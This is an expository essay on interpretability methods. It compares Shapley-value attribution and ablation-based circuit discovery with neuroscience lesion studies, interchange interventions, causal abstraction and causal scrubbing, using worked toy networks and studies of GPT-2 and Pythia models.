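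The same calculation applies to components under one kind of ablation. Suppose four components each send a 0 or a 1 to a later layer that computes this function, and a researcher ablates a component by replacing its signal with a random bit. The averages and scores are then the same.

With a fixed baseline, the same thing can happen if one component suppresses the behaviour. Suppose any one of three copies, A1, A2 and A3, can produce the behaviour, X blocks all three, and Y switches X off. Each copy is sufficient alone, so the minimal sufficient sets are {A1}, {A2} and {A3}, and Y belongs to none of them. Yet Y has the highest Shapley value, 0.45, compared with about 0.28 for each copy and −0.3 for X.

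### Is the value function at fault?

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that using Shapley values for explanation is fundamentally flawed, and suggest that some coalitions should not count. A defender of SHAP can reply that the fault lies in the value function. The average output measures how far a feature shifts the prediction when others are unknown, and x4 does shift it. Relevance concerns which features guarantee the prediction, and there is no reason to expect a score built from averages to measure that.

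*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines a function σ(S) that is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. Fixing more features can't undo a guarantee, so σ is monotonic. If σ replaces the average as the value function, the Shapley value is therefore positive for every relevant feature and zero for every irrelevant one. In the example, x1, x2 and x3 each score 1/3 and x4 scores 0.

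I find the reply convincing as a defence of the formula, but it does not justify scores that researchers have already computed from averages. The repair also requires more computation. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that any score that respects relevance is unlikely to have an efficient algorithm, even for a class of classifiers whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed efficiently. A repaired score still doesn't separate necessity from sufficiency, since both games at the start of this section are monotonic.

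The network with the suppressor also shows that a component can be important even if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. Y is in none of those sets, but ablating Y in the intact network lets X block the behaviour. If a set must remain sufficient whatever other components are restored, {A1} no longer qualifies, because restoring X blocks the behaviour. The minimal sets that meet this stricter condition are {A1, Y}, {A2, Y} and {A3, Y}, all of which contain Y.

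### Testing circuits by ablation

Researchers can test necessity and sufficiency without Shapley values. To test whether a set of components is sufficient, they ablate everything else and measure the behaviour. Finding a small sufficient set is much harder. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many versions of this search are NP-hard for multilayer perceptrons, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. The search remains hard even in shallow networks, and for many of the hard problems even approximate solutions are intractable.

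Adolfi and colleagues call a sufficient circuit quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal breaks it. Such a circuit is easier to find than a minimal one. A researcher can ablate components in a fixed order and use binary search to locate a point where the behaviour disappears. The number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of components, but the resulting circuit may still contain many superfluous ones.

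These are worst-case results, and practical methods do find small circuits, but those circuits may not meet strict standards. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies formal tests to six circuits from the literature. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand matched the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, examined how much a circuit that passes such tests reveals about its individual parts. They gave five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. To find circuits, they used ACDC, a search algorithm that deletes an edge between components if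 replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the model's predictions. For each model, they ran ACDC three times on each of five sets of words, four grouped by word frequency and one mixed, which gave 75 circuits in total.

These definitions apply to whole circuits. Sufficiency is the accuracy that remains when only the circuit's edges carry their normal signals. Necessity is tested by corrupting only those edges, so lower accuracy means a more necessary circuit. Minimality is the fraction of the model's edges that the circuit contains. In the four larger models, the circuits contained about 3% to 12% of the edges on average and kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Corrupting the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six.

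Each circuit therefore looks both sufficient and necessary when tested alone, but repeated searches on the same group of words found different edges. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three runs, and the circuits performed equally well on each other's test data. A set can be necessary even if no member is necessary on its own. In the game where either A or the trio B, C and D suffices, ablating A and B together removes the behaviour, but ablating only one of them does not.

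Taking only the edges that all the circuits share does not solve the problem. In the largest model, the edges that appeared for all five sets of words recovered only 13.7% of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges that appeared for at least three of the five recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. The second game shows how this can happen, since C is the only component that all its minimal sufficient sets share, but it produces nothing on its own.

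Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are interchangeable versions of one computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six models where direct ablation had confirmed that the rules relied on different components, they used the same tests and found different circuits that also functioned differently.

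The result of a sufficiency test also depends on what the researcher leaves intact. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes at least one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation, while edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges. For the edges shared by all five sets of words in the largest model, source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. Restoring a head or layer to compute its Shapley value also restores all of its outgoing edges, so the value can't show which of them the behaviour uses.

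### Requiring every larger set to work

An ordinary sufficiency test examines one coalition, the circuit with everything else ablated. This may not be enough, because in the network with the suppressor, {A1} passes but {A1, X} fails. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, under which every set that includes the causally important components must be enough to compute the network's output on the given input.

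For a circuit of 26 heads in a model with 144, this standard covers 2^118 coalitions, or about 3 × 10^35. Checking them all is impossible, and a random sample may miss the few that fail. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use an adversarial search for the most damaging ablations while training a decomposition of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their components are pieces of the weight matrices. Each piece often spans several attention heads and can be partially ablated.

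The Shapley value averages over coalitions, so a few failures among a vast number of successes hardly affect it. Under the stricter standard, a single failure is enough to reject the proposed set of important components. Passing that standard is therefore much better evidence that the remaining components are irrelevant to the output, though an adversarial search may still miss a damaging combination.

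Hadad and colleagues apply a similar standard to the baseline. They require a circuit to match the full network for every pattern of activity the ablated components could show across a continuous range of inputs, and they use formal verification to prove that it does. In small image classifiers, circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this requirement in only 33% to 63% of cases. The verified circuits met it in every case and were about the same size, but finding one took minutes to an hour and a half on average, while the ordinary methods took less than a second. Verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

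### Finding backups

Ablating components one at a time can miss backups, and the name mover heads of GPT-2 small have eight known ones. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three main name movers changes the model's margin between the two names by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because the backups compensate.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a primary set of components that the researcher supplies. It measures how much the model's output changes when another component u is ablated, first with the primary set intact and then with it removed. The score is the second effect minus the first:

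score(u) = effect of ablating u with the primary set removed − effect of ablating u with the primary set intact

If A is the primary set in the game where either A or the trio suffices, B's score is 1, because ablating B has no effect while A is intact but removes the behaviour once A is gone. B's Shapley value of 1/12 includes the same contribution but does not show that the contribution depends on A's absence.

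Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads using the three name movers as the primary set. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed sets of three other heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, worse than chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much the removal disrupts the model.

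Removing the name movers while holding the selected heads at their original outputs tests whether those heads carry out the repair, because it prevents them from compensating. The margin between the names fell sharply in this test, which is direct evidence that the heads' response to the loss sustains the behaviour.

The method depends on choosing the right primary set, and it can miss backups that cover for one another. If any one of three copies is enough, removing the first leaves two that can each cover for the other, so both score zero until the primary set also includes one of them.

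## Causal relevance and functional role

Suppose a head in GPT-2 small has a high Shapley value for completing sentences with the right name, and the model also fails when a researcher ablates this head alone. The head is then causally relevant to the behaviour. It might copy the name into the prediction, in which case copying is its functional role. Or it might be an enabling condition that adds the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt. The copying heads would need this vector, but it would carry no information about the names. A researcher who knew what every head did would still have to work out how the heads depend on one another before describing a mechanism.

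*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats causal relevance and functional role as separate inferences that need separate evidence. An ablation can establish that changing a component affects the behaviour, but the same effect may fit several accounts of what the component does. Neuroscientists debated this problem long before interpretability researchers began ablating attention heads.

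### Radios and microprocessors

In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, a 2006 recording, the psychologist Richard Gregory points out that a radio may howl when a part is removed, but this does not mean that the part was a howl suppressor. Removing it leaves a "modified total system", in which every other part works differently because its surroundings have changed. Gregory was criticizing the habit, which he attributed to many neurologists, of concluding that a missing piece of brain must have been preventing whatever symptom appeared after its loss.

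If removing a part makes a radio noisier, and the metric is how quiet the radio is, then that part makes a positive marginal contribution. The part may be a capacitor that smooths the power supply, but the measurement would not reveal that. Removing other parts as well gives more modified radios to compare, and each comparison still describes what the remaining parts do with and without the part in question.

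Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the lesion method on a machine that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and the Atari video game system. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked each time whether the processor could still boot Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from booting. Disabling any one of the other 385 stopped one or two of the games.

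A transistor can matter to one game and not to another simply because the two games use the processor differently. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is a Donkey Kong transistor, because the transistors implement simple functions, such as parts of an adder, that aren't specific to any game.

A researcher who compared Shapley values across games could still give a transistor the same misleading label. Let v(S) be 1 if the processor boots Donkey Kong with only the transistors in S working, and 0 otherwise, and assume that restoring a transistor never hurts. All the transistors that Donkey Kong needs, including the supposed Donkey Kong transistor, then share the highest score, which is at most 1/1,560 because there are at least 1,560 of them. For Space Invaders, which boots without that transistor, it scores strictly lower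 than the transistors the game needs.

A transistor may be too small a unit to lesion, since even a one-bit adder contains many. Jonas and Kording grant that lesioning larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. But they say this would not amount to understanding, because knowing which hardware a function depends on is only an early step towards knowing how the hardware computes it. They also warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains. Trained networks differ from both, but one system is enough to show that the obvious reading of complete lesion data can be wrong.

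### The case for lesioning many parts at once

The papers that developed multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis criticize single lesions for a different reason. *Causal localization of neural function* (Keinan, Hilgetag and colleagues, 2004) argues that single lesions are limited in showing how much interacting elements matter. Kaufman and colleagues list the usual reasons why knocking out one gene often has little visible effect: the organism has a duplicate of the gene, an alternative pathway, or another gene whose function overlaps. *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis* (2004) assumes that locating a function causally requires lesioning several elements together.

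Even double dissociations can mislead, although neuroscientists have treated them as the gold standard for assigning functions to brain regions. In a double dissociation, damage to one region impairs task X but not task Y, and damage to another region does the reverse. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell modelled the brain systems that orient an animal towards a stimulus, and their models reproduced paradoxical results from real lesion experiments. Their analysis showed why neither single nor double dissociations support reliable conclusions about function.

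In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) answered Jonas and Kording with an experiment. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a network of 19 neurons that played Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. They then lesioned its neurons and connections, first one at a time and then in the combinations that the Shapley calculation requires.

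Removing neuron 0 along with all 11 of its connections did almost no harm, but removing just one of those connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than any other single lesion. Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 first among the neurons and attributed its importance to the loop. It also gave a large negative score to an input connection from neuron −4, which had looked unimportant when Fakhar and Hilgetag removed it alone.

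To find out why, Fakhar and Hilgetag recorded the neurons' activity during play. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Neuron −4 excites it, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the player freezes while the aliens shoot at it. Removing both the loop and the connection from neuron −4 restores performance, because neuron 0 no longer receives the input that made it overactive.

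Multi-perturbation analysis succeeded here in identifying a neuron and a harmful connection that single lesions had missed, and the recordings confirmed that both were worth studying. But the highest-scoring neuron in a shooting game was the one for doing nothing. Someone guessing its role from its rank would more likely have said that it aimed or fired. Fakhar and Hilgetag caution that the Shapley value by default "does not show what computations were done by individual elements", and call it a first step that shows which elements to focus on.

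Earlier descriptions of the method were less cautious. Keinan and colleagues introduced it as a rigorous way of "deducing causal function localization", and *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* presents it as a response to the challenge of deciphering the neural mechanisms behind an agent's behaviour. "Function" here can mean either a task, such as playing a game, or the operation that a part performs. Locating a task means finding the parts on which performance depends, and lesioning many combinations of parts does this better than lesioning one at a time. But no combination of lesions directly measures the operation a part performs.

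Kaufman and colleagues' results from the nematode worm show the difference between causal relevance and functional role in a living animal. They scored eight pairs of sensory neurons by how much each contributed to the worm's movement towards four attractive chemicals. The ASE pair was the most important for all four. The ASH pair had a negative score, so on average the worm found the attractant more easily without it. That score could reflect ASH responding wrongly to the chemical gradient, slowing the worm down or driving a competing behaviour. Other experiments, using toxic chemicals, showed that ASH helps the worm avoid them.

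### What a lesion leaves out

The two meanings of "function" are also easy to confuse in ordinary lesion research. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes the patient H.M., who developed severe amnesia for new events after surgeons removed parts of his medial temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus. Researchers inferred that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring new memories. The inference is reasonable, but it only means that acquiring memories depends on the hippocampus. It leaves open whether the hippocampus stores the memories, binds their parts together or signals to other regions when to store something.

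Hu and colleagues add an example in which even a behavior's dependence on a component is hard to interpret. A zebra finch's singing breaks down immediately when a particular song region in its brain is suddenly silenced, but it recovers over time if the region is permanently destroyed. According to Hu and colleagues, the sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits, so its effect does not isolate what the region does. An experimenter who saw only the first result might have concluded that the region produces the song.

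Ablating a component in a trained network resembles the sudden silencing. The weights stay fixed, so the network can't relearn the behaviour, and later layers may receive inputs unlike those in training. Some compensation still happens, as with the backup name movers, and Hu and colleagues cite work in which the amount varied across inputs. The measured effect therefore depends on both the component and how the rest of the network after it responds to the ablation.

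Averaging over coalitions does not cancel this effect. When components are restored in random order, on average half of the others are still missing when component i returns. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, only 1/144 of the weight in each Shapley value falls on the comparison with the intact model. There is a good reason to include the other comparisons, since backup components have a measurable effect only when other components are missing. But most of the average then comes from damaged networks, which may not work the way the intact network does.

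Hu and colleagues recommend starting from a hypothesis about the operation and using it to predict where and when an intervention should have an effect, which downstream quantities should change and how, and which should stay roughly the same. Wang and colleagues' test of whether the name movers copy names fits this description. A head that only supplied a constant would have failed this test, however much the model depended on it.

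### Parts and background conditions

Philosophers of science have tried to say what separates a working part of a mechanism from a background condition. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposes a test he calls mutual manipulability. A part is relevant to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part's activity changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour, for instance by giving the subject a task, changes the part's activity. Stopping someone's heart stops them from reading, but handing them a book barely changes their heartbeat, so the heart fails the test. The visual system passes because changing its activity affects reading and reading changes its activity.

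Ablation covers only the first half of this test. The second half requires recording the component's activity on inputs that call for the behaviour and on inputs that don't. A head that writes the same vector in both cases fails the second half, however high its Shapley value under zero ablation. Mean ablation gives such a head a score of zero, so a better baseline might remove enabling conditions from the table altogether.

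This does not always work when a component supplies a scale factor. Suppose a network answers a yes-or-no question about a text of either 10 or 40 words. Component H outputs the length of the text if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Component G always outputs the length. A later layer divides H's output by G's and answers yes if the result is greater than 1/2. All four combinations of length and answer are equally common, and the intact network is always right.

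Mean ablation replaces G's output with 25. On a short text whose correct answer is yes, the later layer computes 10/25 = 0.4 and wrongly outputs no, so accuracy falls to 3/4. The table gives the accuracy for every coalition.

| Components intact | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 |
| G only | 1/2 |
| H only | 3/4 |
| Both | 1 |

G therefore has a Shapley value of 1/8 and H has 3/8. G receives a quarter of the credit, although its output is the same whether the answer is yes or no. An interchange intervention, which replaces a component's output with its output on another input, distinguishes the two components. If the other input is a text of the same length with the opposite answer, replacing H's output reverses the network's answer, while replacing G's changes nothing.

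A component that identifies each token for all later layers is a harder case. Early layers may have to turn the token "Mary" into a richer representation before any later head can use it, and ablating the component that does this would damage performance on nearly every task. High Shapley values on many different tasks would not distinguish this component from one that supplies a constant.

The token identifier passes on the names that the task is about, so it is not an enabling condition in the way a constant bias is. If it represented "Mary" as "John", the model would complete the sentence differently. But it does not find the repeated name, suppress it or copy the other one. Its functional role is the same whether the correct completion is a name, a sum or a capital city.

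Craver's test gives a mixed result for this component. Switching from an arithmetic prompt to a name-completion prompt changes its activity, but only because the tokens differ, and any other change of text would do the same. A researcher who calls the component "the arithmetic expert" because it scores high on arithmetic repeats the mistake about the Donkey Kong transistor. Calling it irrelevant to arithmetic would also be wrong, since the digits have to reach the later layers.

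### Whether the line depends on the description

In both cases, one could object that the difference between a working part and an enabling condition may depend only on how the researcher describes the behaviour. If the behaviour is answering the question correctly, G only keeps the scale right, but if it is giving the same answer whatever the length of the text, G is a major working part. Likewise, the token identifier is part of the mechanism that leads from raw text to a name, but not of one that starts from the tokens' identities.

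The inhibitory loop in the Space Invaders network can be interpreted in the same two ways. In an explanation of how the network aims, the loop is a background condition that keeps the player from freezing, but it is one of the main working parts in an explanation of how the network chooses between acting and waiting.

The objection is correct about the line, and Hu and colleagues accept something close to it when they ask researchers to specify what they want to explain in enough detail to determine what kind of organisation the explanation must capture. But functional roles do not depend on the description. Under either description, G outputs the length of the text and the loop inhibits neuron 0, so a researcher who says that G identifies the answer is wrong in both cases. Researchers determine which operations belong in the explanation when they choose the behaviour to explain, but they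 still need an experiment to find out what those operations are.

Researchers can make nearly any component with a high score count as a working part if they widen the behaviour after seeing the results, for example from "completes the sentence with the right name" to "produces sensible text". They can prevent this by stating the behaviour before they see the results. A narrow behaviour also makes ablation more informative. Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions might have meant more if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step instead of booting a game. Lesions that stopped addition but not other operations would at least point to the adder, though lesioning transistors that carry the clock signal would still stop everything.

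### From roles to organisation

We can know what each part does without knowing how the parts work together. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a region at the front of the mouse's motor cortex, present in both hemispheres. While a mouse waits to respond, activity on both sides predicts its upcoming movement. Each side might sustain this activity alone, the two might hold it redundantly, or each might depend on the other.

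When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Hu and colleagues conclude that either side can maintain the plan and that connections between them let one side restore the other. A table of v for the two sides, with correct movements as the metric, could reveal the redundancy but not whether the sides are independent copies or repair each other, because the repair appears in the timing of the silenced side's activity.

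Researchers can still use data from multiple lesions to form hypotheses about organisation if they already know something about the parts. In the model that Kaufman and colleagues fitted to the yeast data, the genes *ELG1* and *RAD24* contribute even when *REV3* is missing. *REV3* encodes an enzyme that copies DNA, and proteins like those made by the other two genes load the ring that holds such an enzyme to the strand. Kaufman and colleagues therefore predicted that at least one more copying enzyme takes part in the repair, and named a candidate. Without that knowledge of the proteins, the model would suggest only that *ELG1* and *RAD24* can contribute without *REV3*.

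## Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Many different tables of v share one set of Shapley values, and a single table can fit several algorithms, so even the whole table may not identify the algorithm. Suppose a task has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The right answer is the product x1·x2. Let v be the mean, over the four combinations, of the right answer times the network's output. A perfect network then scores 1, and a network whose output is unrelated to the answer scores 0.

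### Three networks with one table

Each of the following networks solves the task with two components, A and B, and B's output is the network's answer.

- In network P, A computes x1·x2 and B copies it.
- In network Q, A outputs the constant 1 and B computes A·x1·x2.
- In network R, A passes on x1 and B multiplies it by x2.

A does all of the multiplying in P and none in Q or R. In R it supplies one of the two numbers, while in Q it is an enabling condition that carries no information about the input. Yet under zero ablation the three networks have the same v for every coalition, because setting A's output to 0 makes B's output 0, and setting B's output to 0 makes the answer 0.

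| Components intact | P, Q and R, zero ablation | P and R, mean ablation | Q, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of A and B | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |

Mean ablation exposes Q, because A's output there is constant. It does not separate P from R, where A's average output is 0.

No other constant baseline would separate P and R either. If A's output is fixed at c, P always outputs c and R outputs c·x2. Neither output is correlated with x1·x2, so v is 0 in both. In Q, the output becomes c·x1·x2, so v for B alone is c, and A's Shapley value is (1 − c)/2. A researcher could therefore give A, which is constant in Q, any score from 0 to 1 by choosing a baseline between 1 and −1.

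Averaging discards some of the missing information. With c = 1, P outputs +1 on every input and R outputs x2, so the individual outputs would distinguish the two networks. Under zero ablation, even the individual outputs are identical, because every ablated network outputs 0.

### Swapping activations

An interchange intervention replaces a component's activation on one input, the base, with its activation on another, the donor, as in the earlier example with texts of two lengths.

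To interpret the result, the researcher needs a high-level model, a short algorithm whose variables stand for what the components supposedly carry. If the hypothesis is that A carries x1·x2, the model computes M = x1·x2 and outputs M. If the hypothesis is that A carries x1, the model computes M = x1 and outputs M·x2. The researcher performs the same swap on M as on A and checks whether the high-level model and the network produce the same output.

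Take the base (+1, +1) and the donor (+1, −1), and test the hypothesis that A carries x1·x2. On the donor, M is −1. Putting this value into the model's run on the base changes its answer from +1 to −1. The networks behave as follows:

- In P, A outputs −1 on the donor. B copies this value, so the network answers −1, as predicted.
- In Q, A outputs 1 on the donor, as it always does. B multiplies it by the base's x1 and x2 and answers +1, so the prediction fails.
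- In R, A outputs the donor's x1, which is +1. B multiplies it by the base's x2, also +1, and answers +1, so the prediction fails.

The hypothesis that A carries x1 predicts an answer of +1. R and Q both give this answer, but the hypothesis is true only of R, and Q matches by coincidence. The donor (−1, +1) shows this, because the hypothesis then predicts −1, and R gives −1 while Q still gives +1.

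Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps in which the network and the high-level model produce the same output. Four bases and four donors make 16 ordered pairs. The table gives the results for three hypotheses, where x1′ and x2′ are the donor's inputs.

| Hypothesis about A | Predicted answer after the swap | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It carries x1·x2 | x1′·x2′ | 100% | 50% | 50% |
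| It carries x1 | x1′·x2 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| It is constant | x1·x2 | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Guessing would achieve 50%, because the two answers are equally common. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, therefore focus particularly on what they call impactful pairs, in which the swap changes the high-level model's answer. For the hypothesis that A carries x1·x2, eight of the 16 pairs are impactful. P gives the predicted answer on all eight, R on four and Q on none. These counts distinguish a component whose swap has no effect from one whose swap changes the answer in the wrong cases.

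The method differs from ablation in comparing the answer with what a specific hypothesis predicts, instead of with the right answer for the base. That comparison can distinguish P from R, because both give wrong answers on half of the swaps, but on different ones. Ablation can also use swaps. If a researcher used random donor activations as the ablation baseline, v for B alone would be 0 in P and R and 1 in Q, exactly as under mean ablation.

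### Matching an algorithm to a network

Geiger and colleagues introduced their 2021 method with the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. They suppose that the network first computes x + y at one location, L1, then adds z. With the base input (1, 2, 3) and the donor input (4, 5, 6), replacing the algorithm's intermediate sum with the donor's gives (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. If L1 carries x + y, the network should also output 12 when L1's activation from the donor run replaces its activation in the base run.

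In the full method, the researcher writes down an algorithm, searches the network for locations that might hold its variables, and tests each one with interchange interventions. If every swap at L1 has the predicted effect, the test supports the conclusion that L1 carries the sum x + y and that the network combines this sum with z to produce the answer. The swaps would still succeed if L1 also held z but later layers did not use the information about z from L1.

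Geiger and colleagues contrast this with attribution methods, which give each location a single number. Their example is a network that adds four inputs, in which one neuron sums the first two and another sums the last two. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both neurons output 7. Integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages a neuron's effect along a path from a baseline, gives each a score of 7. Their Shapley values are also 7 when the metric is the answer itself and the baseline is zero. Swapping in the first neuron's output from the donor (9, 4, 5, 2) raises the answer by 6, while swapping in the second neuron's output from the same donor changes nothing. The swaps show which inputs each neuron depends on. Geiger and colleagues consider the equal scores a limit on what one number can express, not a flaw.

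They also tried the method on language models trained to judge how one sentence relates logically to another. The sentences combined words such as "every", "some" and "not" in complicated ways. A model based on BERT reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 46.3% for a recurrent network. For each candidate location, they took 1,000 examples, each a pair of sentences, and tested swaps for all one million ordered pairs of examples. They then looked for the largest subset of examples within which every swap succeeded.

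For almost every intermediate step tested, BERT matched the algorithm on a sizeable subset of examples, while the recurrent network matched it on much smaller subsets. The best match for the relation between the two object phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the first sentence's object adjective. This match was partial, so the conclusion applies only to the examples in the subset.

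The team also trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations. The probes could read the relation at nearly every location tested, whereas swaps succeeded at only a few. A probe can succeed even when the network doesn't use the information. Integrated gradients, an attribution method, gave high scores to the locations where swaps succeeded and low scores elsewhere. This supports using attribution to choose where to look, but the scores did not show what information the locations carried.

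### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An alignment between them assigns each variable of the algorithm a separate group of neurons and maps the group's possible activations to values of that variable. Neurons outside every group count as details the algorithm leaves out.

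Let τ translate the network's complete state into a state of the algorithm, and let ω translate an intervention i on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(state of the network under i) = state of the algorithm under ω(i).

Intervening on the network and then translating must therefore give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

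Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network whose weights they set by hand. Its input is two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks whether the two shapes in each pair are the same, then compares the results. In the network, four neurons carry the result for the first pair and four others carry the result for the second. There are 81 possible inputs, so swapping one result involves 6,561 combinations of base and donor. Swapping both, each from its own donor, involves 531,441. The network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

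An alignment can fail before the researcher performs any swap. In Q and R, A outputs 1 on both (+1, +1) and (+1, −1), although x1·x2 differs between these inputs. No rule can translate A's output into x1·x2, so this alignment cannot make the algorithm an abstraction of either network. Even with a translation rule, an alignment can fail. In P, a researcher could translate both of A's outputs into the constant 1, but swapping one output for the other would change the network's answer even though the algorithm predicts no change.

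Trained networks rarely satisfy the definition exactly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy. This equals ordinary accuracy when the base and the donor are always the same input, but with different donors it can be lower, even for a network that answers every ordinary input correctly. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example with two true-or-false inputs, testing two variables on 16 ordered pairs each. The network's output differs from the algorithm's on six of the 32 swaps, for a score of 81.25%. Training the network on the swaps raises the score to 100% without changing its answers to ordinary inputs.

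### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) summarises it as testing hypotheses by resampling activations in ways that should preserve behaviour. If the hypothesis is true, performance should stay the same when the researcher replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input that should give the same value. Parts of the computation that supposedly don't matter receive activations from arbitrary inputs.

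To test whether A carries x1·x2, the researcher chooses donors with the same product as the base. P keeps giving the right answer. The donor is either the base itself or the base with both signs reversed, so half of R's answers become wrong. Q still answers correctly because its A never changes, even though the hypothesis is false for Q.

Under the rest of the hypothesis, B gets everything it needs from A. To test this, the researcher replaces the values B receives directly from the input with values from a random donor. P is unaffected because its B has no direct connections to the input, but Q now answers correctly only half the time. A scrubbing test that covered only A would have accepted a description of Q in which the constant component computes the answer. Testing B matters in practice because a high-scoring component in at least one real language model behaves much like Q's A.

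### Carrying a value and computing it

Perfect interchange intervention accuracy does not show that a component computes the variable it carries. Suppose a fourth network has an A that passes on both inputs unchanged, as the pair (x1, x2), and a B that multiplies them. Swapping A's whole output gives the answer x1′·x2′, so the hypothesis that A carries x1·x2 scores 100%. The product depends only on A's output, but B computes it. Swapping the two numbers separately reveals this, because replacing only the first gives x1′·x2. This ambiguity does not arise in P, because A outputs only the product.

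Researchers often need to swap part of a component's output, because a variable may be spread over many neurons and each neuron may help to represent several variables. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the usual solution, a distributed interchange intervention. The researcher transforms the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates and transforms the result back. Distributed alignment search learns the transformation, typically a rotation, by adjusting it until the swaps have the predicted effects.

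The result can depend on the choice of transformation. In the fourth network, swapping a single coordinate cannot transfer the product under any rotation of the pair (x1, x2). It can under a non-linear transformation that relabels (x1, x2) as (x1·x2, x1). Swapping the first new coordinate gives (x1′·x2′, x1), which translates back to the pair (x1, x1·x1′·x2′). B multiplies these two numbers and outputs x1′·x2′, as predicted. The hypothesis that one coordinate of A's output carries the product now scores 100%, even though the multiplication took place in the researcher's transformation.

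### When any algorithm fits

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, if the transformation can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task passes the interchange intervention test as an abstraction of any network that solves the task. They assume that there are at most countably many inputs, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, that each layer can produce every possible answer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. They argue that these conditions hold at least approximately for many real networks, although each can fail.

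Sutter and colleagues go further than the theorem in their experiments, which also include networks that can't do the task. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the name-completion task. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time or in the reverse order. With a flexible non-linear transformation, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights. Sutter and colleagues could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task even after full training.

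Rotations gave a more informative result. In the 410-million-parameter model, swap accuracy under a rotation roughly followed the model's own accuracy as it learned the task. Under an eight-layer non-linear transformation, swap accuracy was almost perfect throughout training, including at the start. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify trusting the rotation more, though doing so is natural. The rotation also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that it too can learn part of the task.

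The strongest reply to the objection is another of their experiments, in which the learned non-linear transformation failed when the test prompts used names that were not in the training prompts. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable transformation exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. Testing on new names and repeating the search on a network with random weights can therefore expose many false matches.

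Banning non-linear transformations altogether would make it impossible to describe any variables the network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues worry that assuming linear representations is too restrictive, and want a theory that can also describe such variables. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear transformations when there is reason to think the variable is stored linearly, and otherwise balancing accuracy against complexity.

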